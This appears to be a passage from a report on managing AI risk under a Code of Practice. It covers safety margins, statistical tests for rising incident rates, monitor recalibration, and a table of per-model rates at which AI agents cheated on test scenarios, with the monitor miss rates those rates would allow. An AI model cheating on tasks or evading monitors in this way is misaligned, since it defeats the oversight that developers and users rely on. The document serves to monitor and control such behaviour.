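If assessments are six months apart, safeguards take two months to install and the test is perfectly accurate, the margin must be about 4.7-fold. If the test might underrate the model by half, the margin must be 9.3-fold. Testing every two months would reduce that 9.3-fold margin to 4.3-fold. A developer can therefore test more often instead of keeping a larger margin, and this would probably cost less.

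The 3.6-month figure describes successive models, so it applies mainly to the margin a developer keeps for its next one. A released model's weights don't improve by themselves, but its margin shrinks when users find better prompts, when the developer connects it to new tools, or when it gets more computing time per answer. Time horizons on software tasks may be a poor guide to other dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, which may increase in jumps. The doubling time could change, so a developer should recalculate the expiry date whenever a new estimate appears.

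The Code already requires a provider to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, as a range of dates or a probability distribution. Signatories discussed such forecasts at an earlier meeting, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. A cautious provider would make its margin expire at the early end of the range, because the model would have a 50% chance of arriving before the median date.

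### Detecting a shift in the rate

Once a model is in use, the developer can compare its record with the forecast, and should track the incident rate, the share of incidents that exceed the margin, and exposure separately for each product and set of tools. The Code's examples of monitoring include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, and analysis of usage logs that protects privacy. It also calls for free access for outside evaluators, usually including the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

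Suppose the forecast implies five incidents a month and eleven occur. If incidents are independent and the true average is still five, the chance of eleven or more is about 1.4%, so the rate has probably risen. But if the average stays at five, a developer that raises an alarm at eleven or more incidents a month has about a 15% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A developer tracking many kinds of failure this way would get false alarms routinely, so a first alarm should prompt an investigation rather than an automatic withdrawal.

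When the old rate comes from a small record, the comparison has to allow for uncertainty in that rate. Suppose an agent caused 8 incidents in one month and 20 in the next, with the same number of tasks. If nothing changed, each of the 28 incidents was equally likely to fall in either month, and the chance that at least 20 fell in the second is about one in 56. If the developer instead treats 8 a month as the known average, the chance of 20 or more comes out at about one in 4,000, which is about 70 times too small and exaggerates the evidence of a change.

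Monthly checks can also miss a slow rise, which a running total called a CUSUM can detect. Each month, the developer adds the incident count to the total and subtracts a fixed allowance, resetting the total to zero if it falls below. To detect a rise from five incidents a month to ten, the standard allowance is (10 − 5) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 5), or about 7.2. Monthly counts of 8, 9, 7, 10 and 9 would all stay below the eleven that triggers the monthly alarm, but they would raise the running total from zero to about 7. The developer chooses the CUSUM's alarm level by simulating months in which the incident rate hasn't changed and checking how often the total crosses that level.

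Developers should check the tail of the severity curve separately, because incidents can become worse without becoming more common. If the old curve puts 10% of incidents above a given severity, about four of 40 new incidents should exceed it, and the chance of ten or more doing so is about 0.5%. A developer that sees ten should refit the curve even if the incident rate has not changed.

These tests work poorly for the rarest failures. If a developer expects one severe failure a year and sets its alarm threshold at four, it has only about a 14% chance of detecting a doubled rate within a year. It should therefore treat a single severe failure as a reason to reassess, and rely on near misses for earlier warning. The Code also lists serious incidents and near misses, including those involving a similar model, as grounds for updating the report to the AI Office.

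A rising incident count may only mean that detection has improved. When a developer installs a better monitor, it should run the old one alongside it for a while and use the overlap to adjust the earlier counts so they are comparable with the new ones. Otherwise it may tighten a guardrail because of incidents that were already happening undetected, or dismiss a real increase as an effect of the new monitor.

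### When to discard the old fit

Some changes make the old curve irrelevant before any new incident occurs. The Code requires an update when a model's capabilities, tools or uses change materially, and if the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before release. In terms of the basic identity, the changes affect different parts of the calculation:

| Event | What it may change | Response |
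|---|---|---|
| New model | Incident rate and tail | Start a new record and give the old one little weight |
| New tools or permissions | Tail and harm per failure | Refit the tail and review the target |
| New users or languages | Incident rate, miss rate and false-block rate | Recalibrate guardrails on a sample of the new traffic |
| New jailbreak in circulation | Miss rate | Retest at once and discard the old miss rate for that attack |

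The security startup Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) shows why a new model needs a new record. Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheated on tasks in the same 25 scenarios. The last column, calculated from those rates, shows the highest share of cheating that a monitor could miss if the developer will accept undetected cheating in one run in 1,000.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Highest acceptable miss rate |
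|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 1.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 0.20% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.16% |

The highest rate is 78 times the lowest, so a company that switched from GPT-6.2 Astra to Gemini 3.8 Flash and kept the same monitor would have about 78 times as much undetected cheating. Staying with one developer does not solve this, since the two Google models' rates differ by a factor of almost eight. The scenarios test for cheating, so these rates probably overstate how often it happens in ordinary work, and the ratios may differ there too. But a company would need evidence that the differences are smaller on its own tasks before reusing the old rate.

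The Code lets providers do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, if they justify the comparison. This saves work when a release differs little from the last one. The reference model can be one that completed the full assessment, or one that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, provided it meets other conditions. An older model may therefore serve as the reference without having gone through the assessment. The comparison should rest on failure rates in the same tests, not only on similar capability scores.

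A developer should also tighten a margin faster than it loosens one. Mehta suggests setting the ordinary buffer from recent measurements, but tightening it immediately after a single dangerous test result. The company could apply the same rule to the refund agent. After a bad week, it could require a person to approve every payment while it investigates, since that costs little and is easy to reverse.

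Dropping the approval step later takes more evidence. Six months without an incident while a person approves each payment show that the agent and the approver together rarely fail, but provide little evidence about the agent alone. The company should instead count how often the approver rejected a payment the agent proposed. If that happened 12 times in 400,000 tasks, the agent's own rate is about 3 per 100,000, three times the limit of 1 per 100,000, and the approval step has to stay.
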